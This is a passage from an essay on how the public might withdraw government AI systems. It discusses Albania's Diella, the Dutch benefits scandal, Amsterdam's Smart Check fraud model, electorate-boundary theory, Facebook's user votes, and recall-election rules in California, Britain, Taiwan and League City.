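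Someone who wants to remove Diella therefore has two options. They can try to remove Rama, whom the decrees make responsible for it, through an election or a vote in parliament. Or they can seek to end its use through an order from Rama or through legislation. Removing Rama would not necessarily end Diella's use. The next prime minister could drop the ministerial title while AKSHI kept the chatbot running on e-Albania, as it did before the title existed.

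The decision binds only Albania, but its reasoning would apply wherever the law gives AI systems no legal personality. A petition there to "dismiss the AI minister" would have no legal object, so its drafter should instead name a use of the system to end or a person to remove.

An AI system's official title can still mislead voters. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports a worry in the Western Balkans that virtual politicians could become scapegoats, and quotes one observer's joke, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." A government could make a show of dismissing its avatar after a scandal and leave every responsible official in place. The court's ruling makes such a dismissal legally meaningless, but voters might still accept it.

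### Recalls of officials over data centres

In the United States, the clearest attempts to remove officials over AI have concerned data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 33 recall efforts over data centres in the first half of 2026. Voters in Independence, Missouri, recalled a councilman. Petitions in San Angelo and Granbury, Texas, failed or were refused.

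Closing a data centre would not withdraw any AI system from public service. Data centres are usually built by private developers who need a city's permission or want its tax breaks, and they make no decisions about residents. Most of the computing may be for customers elsewhere. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its demand for water and electricity without having any view on AI.

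The comparison is still useful because the recalls target the same kind of official. City councils approve data centres and also buy licence-plate cameras and chatbots. The recall efforts show that a decision about AI infrastructure can anger residents enough that they use an existing procedure against the people who made it. They also show that starting a recall is much easier than completing one, partly because of the petition rules.

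The comparison is less useful for predicting whether voters would do the same over software. Residents can see a building site, and the people it disturbs live near one another. The people a fraud classifier refers for checks are scattered across the country, and many will never learn that a model selected them, so a recall campaign against the official responsible would struggle to find the people likely to support it.

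A successful recall does not undo the decision that prompted it. Removing one councillor changes only one vote, and the council would still need a majority to reverse an approval. A developer with a permit or a signed agreement might sue if it did. The same would be true of a contract for an AI system. League City's residents avoided this problem by voting on the cameras directly.

### The Dutch cabinet's resignation

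The best-known scandal involving an algorithm to bring down a government took place in the Netherlands. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefit, often in sums that ruined them. A risk-scoring model helped select which claims staff would check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

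The model was only part of the cause. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small error or a missing payment could cost parents their whole benefit, and the courts upheld this for years. Without the model, the authority would have selected families some other way and could still have ruined them.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Eric Wiebes, the economy minister, who had earlier overseen the tax authority, left at once. The other ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the most seats in the election that March, and he became prime minister again in a new coalition.

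The worst practices had mostly ended before the cabinet resigned. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The tax authority shut down a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters in February 2020, after journalists exposed it. The authority had also stopped using nationality to score claims by that July, when the Dutch data protection regulator found its use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory. By resigning, the cabinet accepted political responsibility for harm that journalists, lawyers, lawmakers and a regulator had already exposed. The resignation did not repay the parents, and compensating them took years.

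The cabinet's resignation also did not end similar practices elsewhere in the Dutch state. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had used a simple scoring formula since 2012 to choose which students to check for grant fraud. The formula used a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home, and it disproportionately selected students with a migration background. DUO kept using it for more than two years after the resignation and suspended it in June 2023, when journalists reported the pattern. The education minister later apologised for indirect discrimination.

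The two systems belonged to different ministries, so there was no reason to expect the resignation to end the use of DUO's formula automatically. But even a national reckoning over discriminatory fraud checks did not lead the government to find and stop another one.

### When a system outlasts the officials

The main argument for removing officials is that only a person can be held to account. Engin and colleagues made this point about authorisation, and it applies equally to withdrawal. Switching off a program does not punish it. If the public could withdraw only systems, an official could buy a bad one, drop it after complaints and buy another without facing any consequences. The Diella decision strengthens the argument because it leaves all legal responsibility with people.

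A system can outlast everyone who approved it. The UK Department for Work and Pensions has used the Advances Model since 2021, when Thérèse Coffey was its secretary of state. Coffey left the post in September 2022, and Chloe Smith, Mel Stride, Liz Kendall and Pat McFadden have held it since. In July 2024 voters also replaced the governing party. The department kept using the model while the people at the top of the chain of delegation changed completely.

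A new minister inherits hundreds of systems and contracts, and each continues unless someone decides to stop it. A model can therefore stay in use without anyone hiding or defending it. Ending its use takes work, since staff may have forgotten how to do the task without it.

The argument for accountability still holds despite this reply, because responsibility can pass to whoever holds the post. Any of Coffey's successors could have ended the use of the model, and each was answerable for keeping it. In practice that responsibility is weaker, because a successor can truthfully say that someone else chose the system, and voters may think it unfair to remove a person for failing to notice an inherited system. Each change of personnel therefore tends to weaken the case for removing an official without weakening the case for ending a harmful use.

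A procedure aimed only at officials is not enough for a system that may run for a decade. Drafters must also provide a separate power to end the system's use, which people can exercise even when nobody still in office deserves to be removed.

To help keep officials accountable, a further rule could give each new holder of the responsible post 90 days to confirm the system's use in writing or end it. Someone in office would then always have made the decision personally. Busy officials might sign without reading, so the confirmation should include the system's current error rates for each group and the date of its last test. An official who signed below those figures could not later blame a predecessor.

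## Deciding who counts as the governed

Anyone drafting a procedure for withdrawing an AI system has to decide who "the governed" are before any votes are counted. In League City, the power to end the system's use belonged to the city's voters. People too young to vote had no say, and neither did drivers from elsewhere, although the same cameras recorded their cars.

### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

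Suppose a city holds a ballot on whether commuters may vote on its cameras. Somebody must first decide whether commuters may take part in that ballot. Limiting it to residents assumes that residents are entitled to exclude commuters, while including commuters assumes that they belong. A preliminary ballot to decide who may take part would need an electorate of its own, and so on without end.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it, and Frederick Whelan examined it at length in 1983. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* quotes Whelan's conclusion that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so it cannot settle the "logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". Dahl's example was Ireland, where a Unionist and a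 nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and accept majority rule, yet disagree about whose majority counted.

In practice, the law stops the regress by supplying an electorate that somebody defined earlier. This allows a vote, although it does not prove that the electorate is the right one. A city can do the same for AI systems by defining the electorate before a system is in dispute. If it waits until people know how each group feels about the system, whoever chooses the electorate may also be choosing the result.

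### Four answers and their weaknesses

The usual answer is that the voters of the jurisdiction decide. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens living in a fixed territory. This answer is practical because the voter roll already exists, and the same voters decide many other questions together, so those who lose one vote can hope to win another. Some theorists add that a shared history or culture makes people readier to listen to one another. The best objection is that territory is a poor guide to who bears the consequences. Fung and Gray write that some people have no democratic avenue for protecting interests that a decision profoundly affects.

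The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey the decision. Arash Abizadeh, one of its best-known defenders, argues that a state owes a justification to everyone it coerces, and that foreigners should therefore have a say in border controls, which coerce them as well as citizens. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, work out the most credible account of what it is to be subject to a law and still find serious difficulties with it. They conclude that the principle needs to be supplemented by a broader one based on who is affected. The broader principle matters for public software, which can affect people without requiring them to obey anything, as when a city's scheduling system sends fewer repair crews to one district and its streetlights stay broken.

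Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects may take part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who the voters are. Replacing a fraud model with home visits, for example, would burden different people than keeping the model would. To avoid this circularity, Robert Goodin proposed in 2007 including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible question might affect, which would entitle nearly everyone in the world to vote on nearly everything.

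*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of finding the right boundaries. The paper also points out that the principle can exclude people, since anyone a decision does not affect loses their vote. If people earn a vote by having interests at stake, it is not obvious that their votes should be equal. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, accept unequal votes and argue that a vote's weight should depend only on how far the decision affects the voter's interests.

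A narrower rule would count only people with a lasting stake in the service. It resembles Rainer Bauböck's account of citizenship, which bases membership of a political community on whether a person's well-being is tied to the community's future. For a public service, that would mean the people who rely on it regularly. The rule avoids giving everyone in the world a vote, but someone has to judge whose stake is large enough, and staff and suppliers have a stake too. The idea also has a bad history, because defenders of property qualifications for voting once argued that only property owners had a real stake in the country.

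### Who gets a vote on Amsterdam's camera cars

Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules. According to Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, the cars photograph the number plates of parked vehicles, and software checks each plate against a national parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector checks four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading. If the inspector finds none, the owner gets a fine and has six weeks to appeal.

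The table shows who could vote on ending the system under each rule. The city roll is the Dutch municipal election roll, and a "lasting stake" means parking in Amsterdam regularly.

| Group | City roll | Subject to the system | Affected by it | Lasting stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who are not Dutch citizens | EU citizens in; others in after five years' legal residence | In if they park | In | In if they park regularly |
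| Children | Out | Out, as they do not drive | In, because parking policy affects the air they breathe | Out |
| Visitors who park for a day | Out | In | In | Out |
| People wrongly fined | In only if they are city voters | In | In | In only if they park regularly |
| Local taxpayers without a car | In | Out | In | Out |
| Car owners living abroad | Out | In if the city can fine them | In | Out, unless they park there regularly |

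A resident who has never driven can vote under the city roll, but a nurse who drives in from Haarlem five days a week can't. Under the stake rule, the nurse can vote and the resident can't. Only the affected rule includes every group in the table, but it would be the hardest to administer because the city has no list of everyone who breathes its air.

None of the rules treats people who were wrongly fined as a separate group. If they can vote at all, they vote alongside a much larger number of people who have never had problems with the system.

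Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and identified representation as one of the main problems with involving the public. The interviews also suggested that cities should connect any new way of challenging an AI system to their existing democratic practices. This is a reason to start from the city roll and then ask who is missing from it or outnumbered on it.

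### A city of 200,000 adults

Imagine a city with 200,000 adults, 12,000 of whom claim a benefit that an AI system screens for fraud. Among the claimants, 9,600 (80%) want to end the system, as do 56,400 (30%) of the other 188,000 adults. Together they make up 66,000 people, or 33% of the city's adults. If everyone eligible votes, a majority vote would end the system if only claimants are eligible, but keep it if all adults are.

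| Rule | To end the system | To keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults vote | 66,000 | 134,000 | Stays |
| Only claimants vote | 9,600 | 2,400 | Ends |
| Ending it requires a majority of claimants and of all adults | Claimants' majority only | Citywide majority | Stays |
| Keeping it requires a majority of claimants and of all adults | Claimants' majority only | Citywide majority | Ends |
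| All adults vote, and each claimant's vote counts 10 times | 152,400 | 155,600 | Stays |
| All adults vote, and each claimant's vote counts 11 times | 162,000 | 158,000 | Ends |

The citywide vote treats every adult equally, but it gives the claimants very little influence. Ending the system would take the votes of about 47% of the other residents if all 12,000 claimants voted to end it, and 53% if none did.

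*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) suggests that residents who don't claim benefits would be poor substitutes for claimants in a vote, even if they tried to vote in claimants' interests. The study asked people whether they would let AI make welfare decisions under 20 different trade-offs, typically with faster payment as the advantage. Claimants were consistently less willing than non-claimants, although the size of the gap varied. Claimants could estimate non-claimants' preferences without bias, but non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. The 80% and 30% in the example are invented, and the study doesn't show that a real gap would be so wide.

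A claimants-only vote corrects that but excludes other people with a stake in the decision. The remaining 188,000 adults help to pay for the benefit and for any fraud the system would have caught, and some of them will need the benefit next year. The roll would also omit some of the people with the strongest complaints, because someone whose claim the city refused after the system wrongly flagged it is no longer a claimant.

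A two-part rule gives each group a veto, and the drafter has to decide whether the veto blocks ending the system or keeping it. If ending the system requires both majorities, the claimants in this example gain nothing. And if the system were lax, 6,000 claimants, half of their group and 3% of the city's adults, could save it even if the other 194,000 adults wanted to replace it. If keeping the system requires both majorities, the same 6,000 could end it against everyone else's wishes. Either version is defensible, depending on whether the drafter thinks it is worse to lose a useful system or to keep a harmful one.

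Weighted votes are a possible compromise, and they follow Angell and Huseby's reasoning. But raising the weight of a claimant's vote from 10 to 11 would change the result from keeping the system to withdrawing it. No theory of affected interests is precise enough to justify one of those weights over the other, so whoever sets the weight could decide the outcome. At a weight of 11, claimants would cast 41% of the votes while making up 6% of the adults.

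Giving every claimant's vote the same weight would also be crude, because a claimant who waits weeks for money because of a false alarm has far more at stake than one who is paid on time. To follow the principle strictly, the city would have to assess how much each voter has at stake, which would mean examining people's finances before letting them vote.

Quadratic voting avoids this by letting voters show how much they care. Everyone receives the same number of credits to spend across several questions, and the credits a voter spends on a question equal the square of the votes they cast on it. A claimant who cast 11 votes against the system would spend 121 credits, while a neighbour who cast one vote would spend 1. Cohen and Suzor (2024) object in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that this doesn't restrain a majority that is strongly opposed to equity. In the example, 131,600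 non-claimants want to keep the system, and any who felt strongly could also cast extra votes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted a body representing claimants about Smart Check, a fraud-screening system, but gave that body no vote. The city began designing the system in 2019 to score social assistance applications and flag those that needed investigation. The model's output was only advisory. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. An investigation could still be a serious burden, because officials can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits.

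The Participation Council was an advisory committee of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, reports that in March 2022 the committee told the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The committee wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the committee also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment.

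According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and most of that gap disappeared.

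In the live pilot, between April and August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Even which group was disadvantaged depended on the measure. The original model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, and this was the measure the city used. But when the model flagged someone, it was wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6% of the time) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%). City officials chose their measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Their choice was reasonable but also political, and it helped determine whose complaint counted.

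Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. The city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that its analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding the applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse published the figures behind its analysis, which makes its account easier to check. Neither account directly compares the two methods within the pilot, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening.

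Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended Smart Check. In late November 2023 he told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." His reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending it earlier that month. The elected councillors agreed to the decision on 17 April 2024. They had learned of the pilot only in March 2023, shortly before it began. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. By 2024 the Participation Council no longer existed.

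Claimants' representatives had warned of discrimination 20 months before the city stopped using Smart Check. If their advice had been binding, Smart Check would never have scored the nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. But the city might have abandoned a test that revealed bias among its own caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When Smart Check ended, the city went back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

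A letter from a committee of 15 also cannot show how Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients would have voted. Smart Check screened new applicants, so most of the people it would affect had not yet applied and could not have been on a voter roll. Giving the Participation Council a more modest power, to force a vote of the elected council, would have avoided much of this difficulty. Its objection would then have led councillors to debate Smart Check in 2022, before the city tried it on live applications.

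### Facebook's users as an electorate

Facebook once treated its users as an electorate. The company is private and its policies are not laws, but its experiment shows what can happen when the operator of a service decides who may vote. Under a 2009 rule, a proposed policy change went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). The result was binding only if more than 30% of active users voted.

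In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the voting system and put the proposal to a vote. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports that in December 589,141 users (88%) voted to keep the existing documents, which preserved the right to vote, and 79,731 voted for the change. Turnout was just under 0.07% of Facebook's roughly one billion users. The quorum was about 300 million, so the result was not binding, and Facebook ended user voting.

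The low turnout doesn't show that users were content to lose their vote. Quorums can distort turnout in any election, but this quorum was practically out of reach. Facebook's previous vote, in June 2012, attracted 342,632 of 900 million users, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012). Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* criticized Facebook at the time for planning to notify only the roughly two million people who followed its governance page. If all of them had voted, turnout would have been about 0.2%.

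After the first vote under the system, which had a quorum of about 60 million, a Facebook representative said the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The threshold was still 30% in 2012, and researchers had already called the exercise "democracy theatre".

Facebook also controlled the user count that determined the quorum. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* notes that critics objected to the company's definition of an "active" user, which did not necessarily require a visit to facebook.com. A broad definition raises the count, which impresses advertisers and makes the quorum harder to reach. Counting only users also left out people without accounts who appeared in other people's photographs and messages.

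Facebook announced before the June vote that an independent auditor would check the count, but an audit could not fix the voting rules. *A Democracy called Facebook?* found that only two of eleven policy changes proposed over three years drew enough comments to reach a vote.

A city's benefit claimants are a very different electorate from Facebook's users. The city already has a way to contact every claimant, and the benefit matters far more to most of them than a website's terms. Facebook's turnout, equivalent to eight voters among 12,000 claimants, is therefore weak evidence that claimants would not vote. The Facebook vote is much better evidence that the body whose system is at stake should not define the roll, send the notices and set the quorum.

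### Whether the public should decide at all

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the public left decisions about AI to the institutions it already has. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, and makes five objections:

- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need to make AI legitimate.
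- Broad participation duplicates existing forms of government.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the demand.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The objection about legitimacy is weak against a fraud screen, because a city that investigates people is plainly using public power. The objection about duplication is stronger for a city than for a private company, since voters already elect the city council. Amsterdam is also an example of moral short-sightedness, because ending the algorithm satisfied its critics and returned applicants to a biased process that attracted much less attention. As for resources, meetings and ballots take time, and people who are short of money often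 have little time to spare.

Yet Amsterdam also shows the limits of relying on existing institutions. Its elected councillors heard about Smart Check years after work on it began. Himmelreich's remedy would improve on this by requiring the city to tell them earlier and let them decide. But it would not by itself give claimants more influence over councillors who depend on everyone else's votes.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks and warn only against dismissing it too early. Supporters of democratisation need not want a vote on everything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) leaves open which decisions should be democratic, but its examples are large, such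 as whether AI agents can be legal persons or how AI should run major infrastructure. A fraud screen in one city is much smaller, though it may matter more to the people it flags.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, go further. They propose that every individual and community affected by AI systems should have a right to shape and govern them. Existing rights to an explanation or to contest a decision mostly help one person at a time. The "Right to AI" would be collective, and it would cover a system's objectives, its data and the level of risk people are willing to accept. Mushkani and colleagues give four reasons:

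- Decisions that affect the public need the public's input to be legitimate.
- Models trained on large datasets may overlook the values of minorities.
- People should be able to form their own views without a few companies controlling what they see.
- Society produces the data on which AI depends, so it should share control of that data.

The proposal answers Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy, at least for systems that control access to welfare or work. But it gives the right to everyone "affected" without settling who they are. It is more useful as a test of whether participation gives people any power. Mushkani and colleagues adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Amsterdam's Participation Council was on the consultation rung, which Arnstein counted as tokenism. Its members changed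 the model's variables but could not stop the project.

Cohen and Suzor put more faith in "public contestation", people's ability to challenge a decision collectively after it is made, than in votes. They observe that a majority may share an interest, such as freedom from harassment, yet fail to recognise a threat to it that falls mainly on a marginalised group. Citizens' assemblies can also miss such a threat if nobody from the group takes part, and contestation gives the people left out another chance to be heard.

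Cohen and Suzor argue that contestation depends on three conditions. People must be able to organise, power must be divided so that the decision-maker is not the only judge, and the public needs information from independent sources. Their article is mainly about AI companies, but the conditions apply equally to a city. Amsterdam met the information condition unusually well by giving journalists its code and running their tests on its data. It did worse on dividing power, because it had built Smart Check and could also overrule the claimants' committee.

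Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way for people to raise concerns without a vote, which would let even a small group be noticed. Anyone in the "affected population" could report a bad experience with a particular system. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns (such as one group suffering more than others), and act when a pattern met a condition set in advance.

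Dai and colleagues have the administrator decide who belongs to the affected population. A mistake matters less than it would in an election, because a report from someone with a weak connection to the system does not cancel anyone else's. But people can report a problem with an AI system only if they know it was involved. A city that relies on reports should therefore tell people when a system has selected them for investigation, and give them somewhere other than the investigating department to complain.

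## Withdrawal by petition and popular vote: recall elections

Besides defining who may vote, the rules for a recall election set how many signatures a petition needs, how long organizers have to collect them, and how to treat eligible voters who stay home. Each of these rules can decide whether the same electorate keeps or removes someone.

More than 25 countries allow recall at some level of government, according to the *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. The report draws on a comparative study by the political scientists Uwe Serdült and Yanina Welp, who link the spread of recall since the 1980s to demands for more direct participation. They also report that its use is growing, in big cities as well as small municipalities. In Poland, only 16 of the 111 municipalities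 that held recall votes between 2010 and 2014 dismissed the mayor, while in 17 US states, 75 of 150 attempts in 2011 succeeded.

### From petition to replacement

The rules for recalling a governor of California, a British member of Parliament and a Taiwanese legislator differ at almost every step. The Taiwanese column gives the rules that applied to the 2025 recall votes.

| Step | Governor of California | British MP | Taiwanese legislator |
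|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Registered voters | The Speaker of the House of Commons, after one of three triggers | 1% of the constituency's voters |
| Grace period | None | None, but no petition in the six months before a scheduled general election | First year in office |
| Grounds | Any | A prison sentence, a suspension of at least 10 sitting days, or a conviction for false expenses claims | Any |
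| Signatures | 12% of the total vote at the last election for governor, with a minimum in each of five counties | 10% of registered voters | 10% of registered voters |
| Time to collect them | 160 days | Six weeks | 60 days |
| Vote on removal | Simple majority | None: the signatures alone remove the MP | More votes for removal than against, and votes for removal from at least 25% of registered voters |
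| Replacement | The lieutenant governor, under a change that voters approved in November 2026 | By-election, in which the MP may stand | By-election, in which the legislator may not stand |
| Next attempt | After six months | After a new trigger | Not in the same term |

California's constitution requires petitioners to give a reason but forbids courts to review whether that reason is good enough. Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015, by contrast, does not let voters start a petition on the ground that they dislike an MP's policies. The Venice Commission prefers rules about procedure to rules about grounds, because recall is a political judgement. It adds that voters should not decide matters that belong to an independent court, such as whether a mayor committed a crime.

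The same division works for an AI system. Residents could vote to end its use because they do not want the city to watch them, without proving that it malfunctions. If they think it breaks discrimination law, they need to go to court, and a majority vote to keep the system should not protect it from a legal challenge.

A grace period before recall makes less sense for software than for people. A new legislator needs time to show results, but a faulty classifier can refuse or delay payments on its first day. Testing before launch should replace a trial period on the public, and collecting signatures already delays any recall by weeks or months.

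Deadlines can decide whether a vote takes place. Petitioners against Governor Gavin Newsom of California needed 1,495,709 signatures and were far short when their 160 days ran out in November 2020. A judge gave them until March 2021 because of the pandemic, and they finished with about 1.7 million valid signatures. In Britain, the first petition under the 2015 Act, against Ian Paisley of North Antrim in 2018, fell 444 signatures short, with 9.4% of voters signing. Officials had opened three signing places, although the law allowed ten. Between 13% and 28% of voters signed each of the next four petitions, up to 2023, and each petition removed the MP.

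A signature threshold that is reasonable for removing a governor may be too high for the people most exposed to an AI system to meet on their own. In the imaginary city of 200,000 adults, a 10% threshold would require 20,000 signatures, 8,000 more than if all 12,000 benefit claimants signed. The city could add a second route, under which signatures from 10% of claimants, or 1,200 people, would also force a vote, though the rest of the city could still outvote them.

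Officials then check the signatures against the voter roll to guard against forgery. In 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged party workers with copying names from membership lists onto recall petitions. But whoever checks a petition also sees who signed it, and benefit claimants might not want the fraud department to have a list of its critics. An election office should therefore verify the signatures and keep the names from the department.

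California already takes some of these duties away from the official facing recall. The governor normally calls a recall election, which must take place 60 to 80 days after certification, according to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*. When the governor is the target, the secretary of state takes over the governor's role in the recall, according to the summary of the constitutional amendment published by CalMatters. A court should decide disputes about dates and signature counts. The Venice Commission calls such remedies "indispensable guarantees" for a process so open to manipulation.

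California's recent reform concerns how a recalled official is replaced. Until now, voters have decided on one ballot whether to remove the official and who should take over. The replacement candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority. An official supported by 49% of voters could therefore be replaced by someone with far less support.

In 2003, 55% of California voters chose to remove Governor Gray Davis, and Arnold Schwarzenegger won the vote to replace him with just under 49% in a field of 135. In 2021, 62% voted to keep Governor Gavin Newsom, and 46 candidates ran to replace him. The 2021 election cost taxpayers about $200 million (Wolffe, 2026, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*). The only other state officials whose recalls have qualified for the ballot since 1913 are nine legislators, five of whom lost their seats.

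Proposition 5, which had about 52% of the vote with 91% counted, removes the second question from the recall ballot. Democratic lawmakers had argued that the old ballot confused voters and could produce undemocratic results, while Republicans said the change would dilute voters' power. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 5* (2026) explains that the lieutenant governor will take over from a recalled governor. If the recall comes early in the term, voters will choose a new governor at the next statewide election. Otherwise, the lieutenant governor will serve out the term. A recalled legislator's seat will usually be filled by a special election, and the California Secretary of State notes that the recalled legislator may run in it.

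### How a quorum can reward staying at home

A quorum is supposed to stop a small, determined group from removing someone while most people take no interest. A turnout quorum sets a minimum number of voters, whichever way they vote, while a floor sets a minimum number of votes for removal.

Suppose a town has 100,000 registered voters. Of these, 30,000 will vote to remove the mayor, and another 15,000 support the mayor and could vote or stay at home. The town might require a turnout of 40%, or require 25% of registered voters to vote for removal.

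| | The mayor's supporters vote | The mayor's supporters stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against removal | 30,000 to 15,000 | 30,000 to 0 |
| Turnout | 45% | 30% |
| Result with a 40% turnout quorum | Mayor goes | Mayor stays |
| Result with a 25% floor for removal | Mayor goes | Mayor goes |

With the turnout quorum, a vote for the mayor also counts toward the quorum. If 30,000 people vote for removal and 9,999 vote for the mayor, turnout is one short of the required 40,000 and the mayor stays. If one more supporter votes, the mayor is removed. With the floor, supporters can't block removal by staying home, so the mayor's side can win only by matching the 30,000 votes for removal.

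Politicians know that when a recall requires a minimum turnout, they can defeat it by persuading voters to stay home. In 2013 the governing party urged residents of Warsaw to boycott a vote on removing the mayor, Hanna Gronkiewicz-Waltz. About 25% of registered voters took part, short of the 29% quorum, and the Venice Commission attributes the recall's failure largely to the boycott call. A boycott also weakens the secret ballot, because neighbours and employers can assume that anyone who goes to the polling station wants the mayor out.

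The economist Luís Aguiar-Conraria and the political scientist Pedro Magalhães studied referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. They found that turnout quorums, which are meant to ensure wide participation, raised abstention by more than ten percentage points.

Taiwan has tried both a turnout quorum and a minimum number of votes for removal. Until 2016, a recall needed a turnout of at least half the electorate. In February 2015, about 97% of those who voted wanted to remove the legislator Alex Tsai, but he stayed in office because only about a quarter of the electorate voted. The legislature then replaced the quorum with a requirement that at least 25% of the electorate vote for removal. In June 2020, Han Kuo-yu, the mayor of Kaohsiung, asked supporters not to vote in his recall election. He lost office by 939,090 votes to 25,051, with about 575,000 needed for removal. Turnout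 was 42%, so the recall would have failed under the old quorum.

The recalls of 2025 were much larger. Civic groups, supported by the governing Democratic Progressive Party, tried to remove 31 legislators of the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, which controlled the legislature with its allies. Voters kept 24 in July and the other seven in August. Votes against removal outnumbered votes for it in every constituency, so the legislators would have kept their seats even without a minimum vote requirement. Their supporters had a reason to turn out, so the result is good evidence of what the voters wanted.

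A floor has a drawback too, because it can block a removal that almost everyone who votes supports. In the town of 100,000, a vote of 24,000 to 1,000 for removal would fail, and the mayor would stay in office because 75,000 people did not vote. The Venice Commission's 2007 code on referendums advises against both turnout quorums and floors. A drafter who follows that advice can reduce the risk of a tiny turnout by holding the vote on the same day as a general election. People will be at the polling station anyway, which makes a boycott much harder to organise.

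### League City's vote on its cameras

League City, Texas, voted on licence-plate cameras on 3 November 2026, the day of the national midterm elections. According to ABC13 Houston's *League City voters could soon decide future fate of Flock cameras* (2026), Mayor Nick Long proposed the ballot question in response to residents' concerns rather than a petition. Many German states remove mayors similarly, with the council starting the recall and the voters deciding.

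The council agreed in August to hold the public vote. ABC13 Houston's *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot* (2026) reports that the council voted 6–1, with Chad Tressler against, while FOX 26 Houston's *League City Councilmembers unanimously vote to allow voters to decide* reports 7–0.

Proposition A was a "nonbinding statement of voter preference" on whether the city's police should "continue using automated license plate reader cameras at fixed locations on public roadways" to enforce the law. In October, however, the council unanimously resolved to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of a "no" vote being certified. Long explained that there would be "no second vote needed" (Runnels, 2026, *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras*).

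The promise was more credible because councillors made it before they knew which side would win, so backing out would have embarrassed them whatever the result. But the promise does not oblige a later council to keep the cameras off the roads.

The city's 55 cameras record each passing vehicle's plate, make, model and colour, and details such as dents and bumper stickers. Percival reports that more than 400 agencies could search the records and that local police used the system about 200 times a month. Police said the cameras were involved in 305 investigations in a year, and Long mentioned the recovery of a missing 15-year-old. "They definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns," he told a council meeting.

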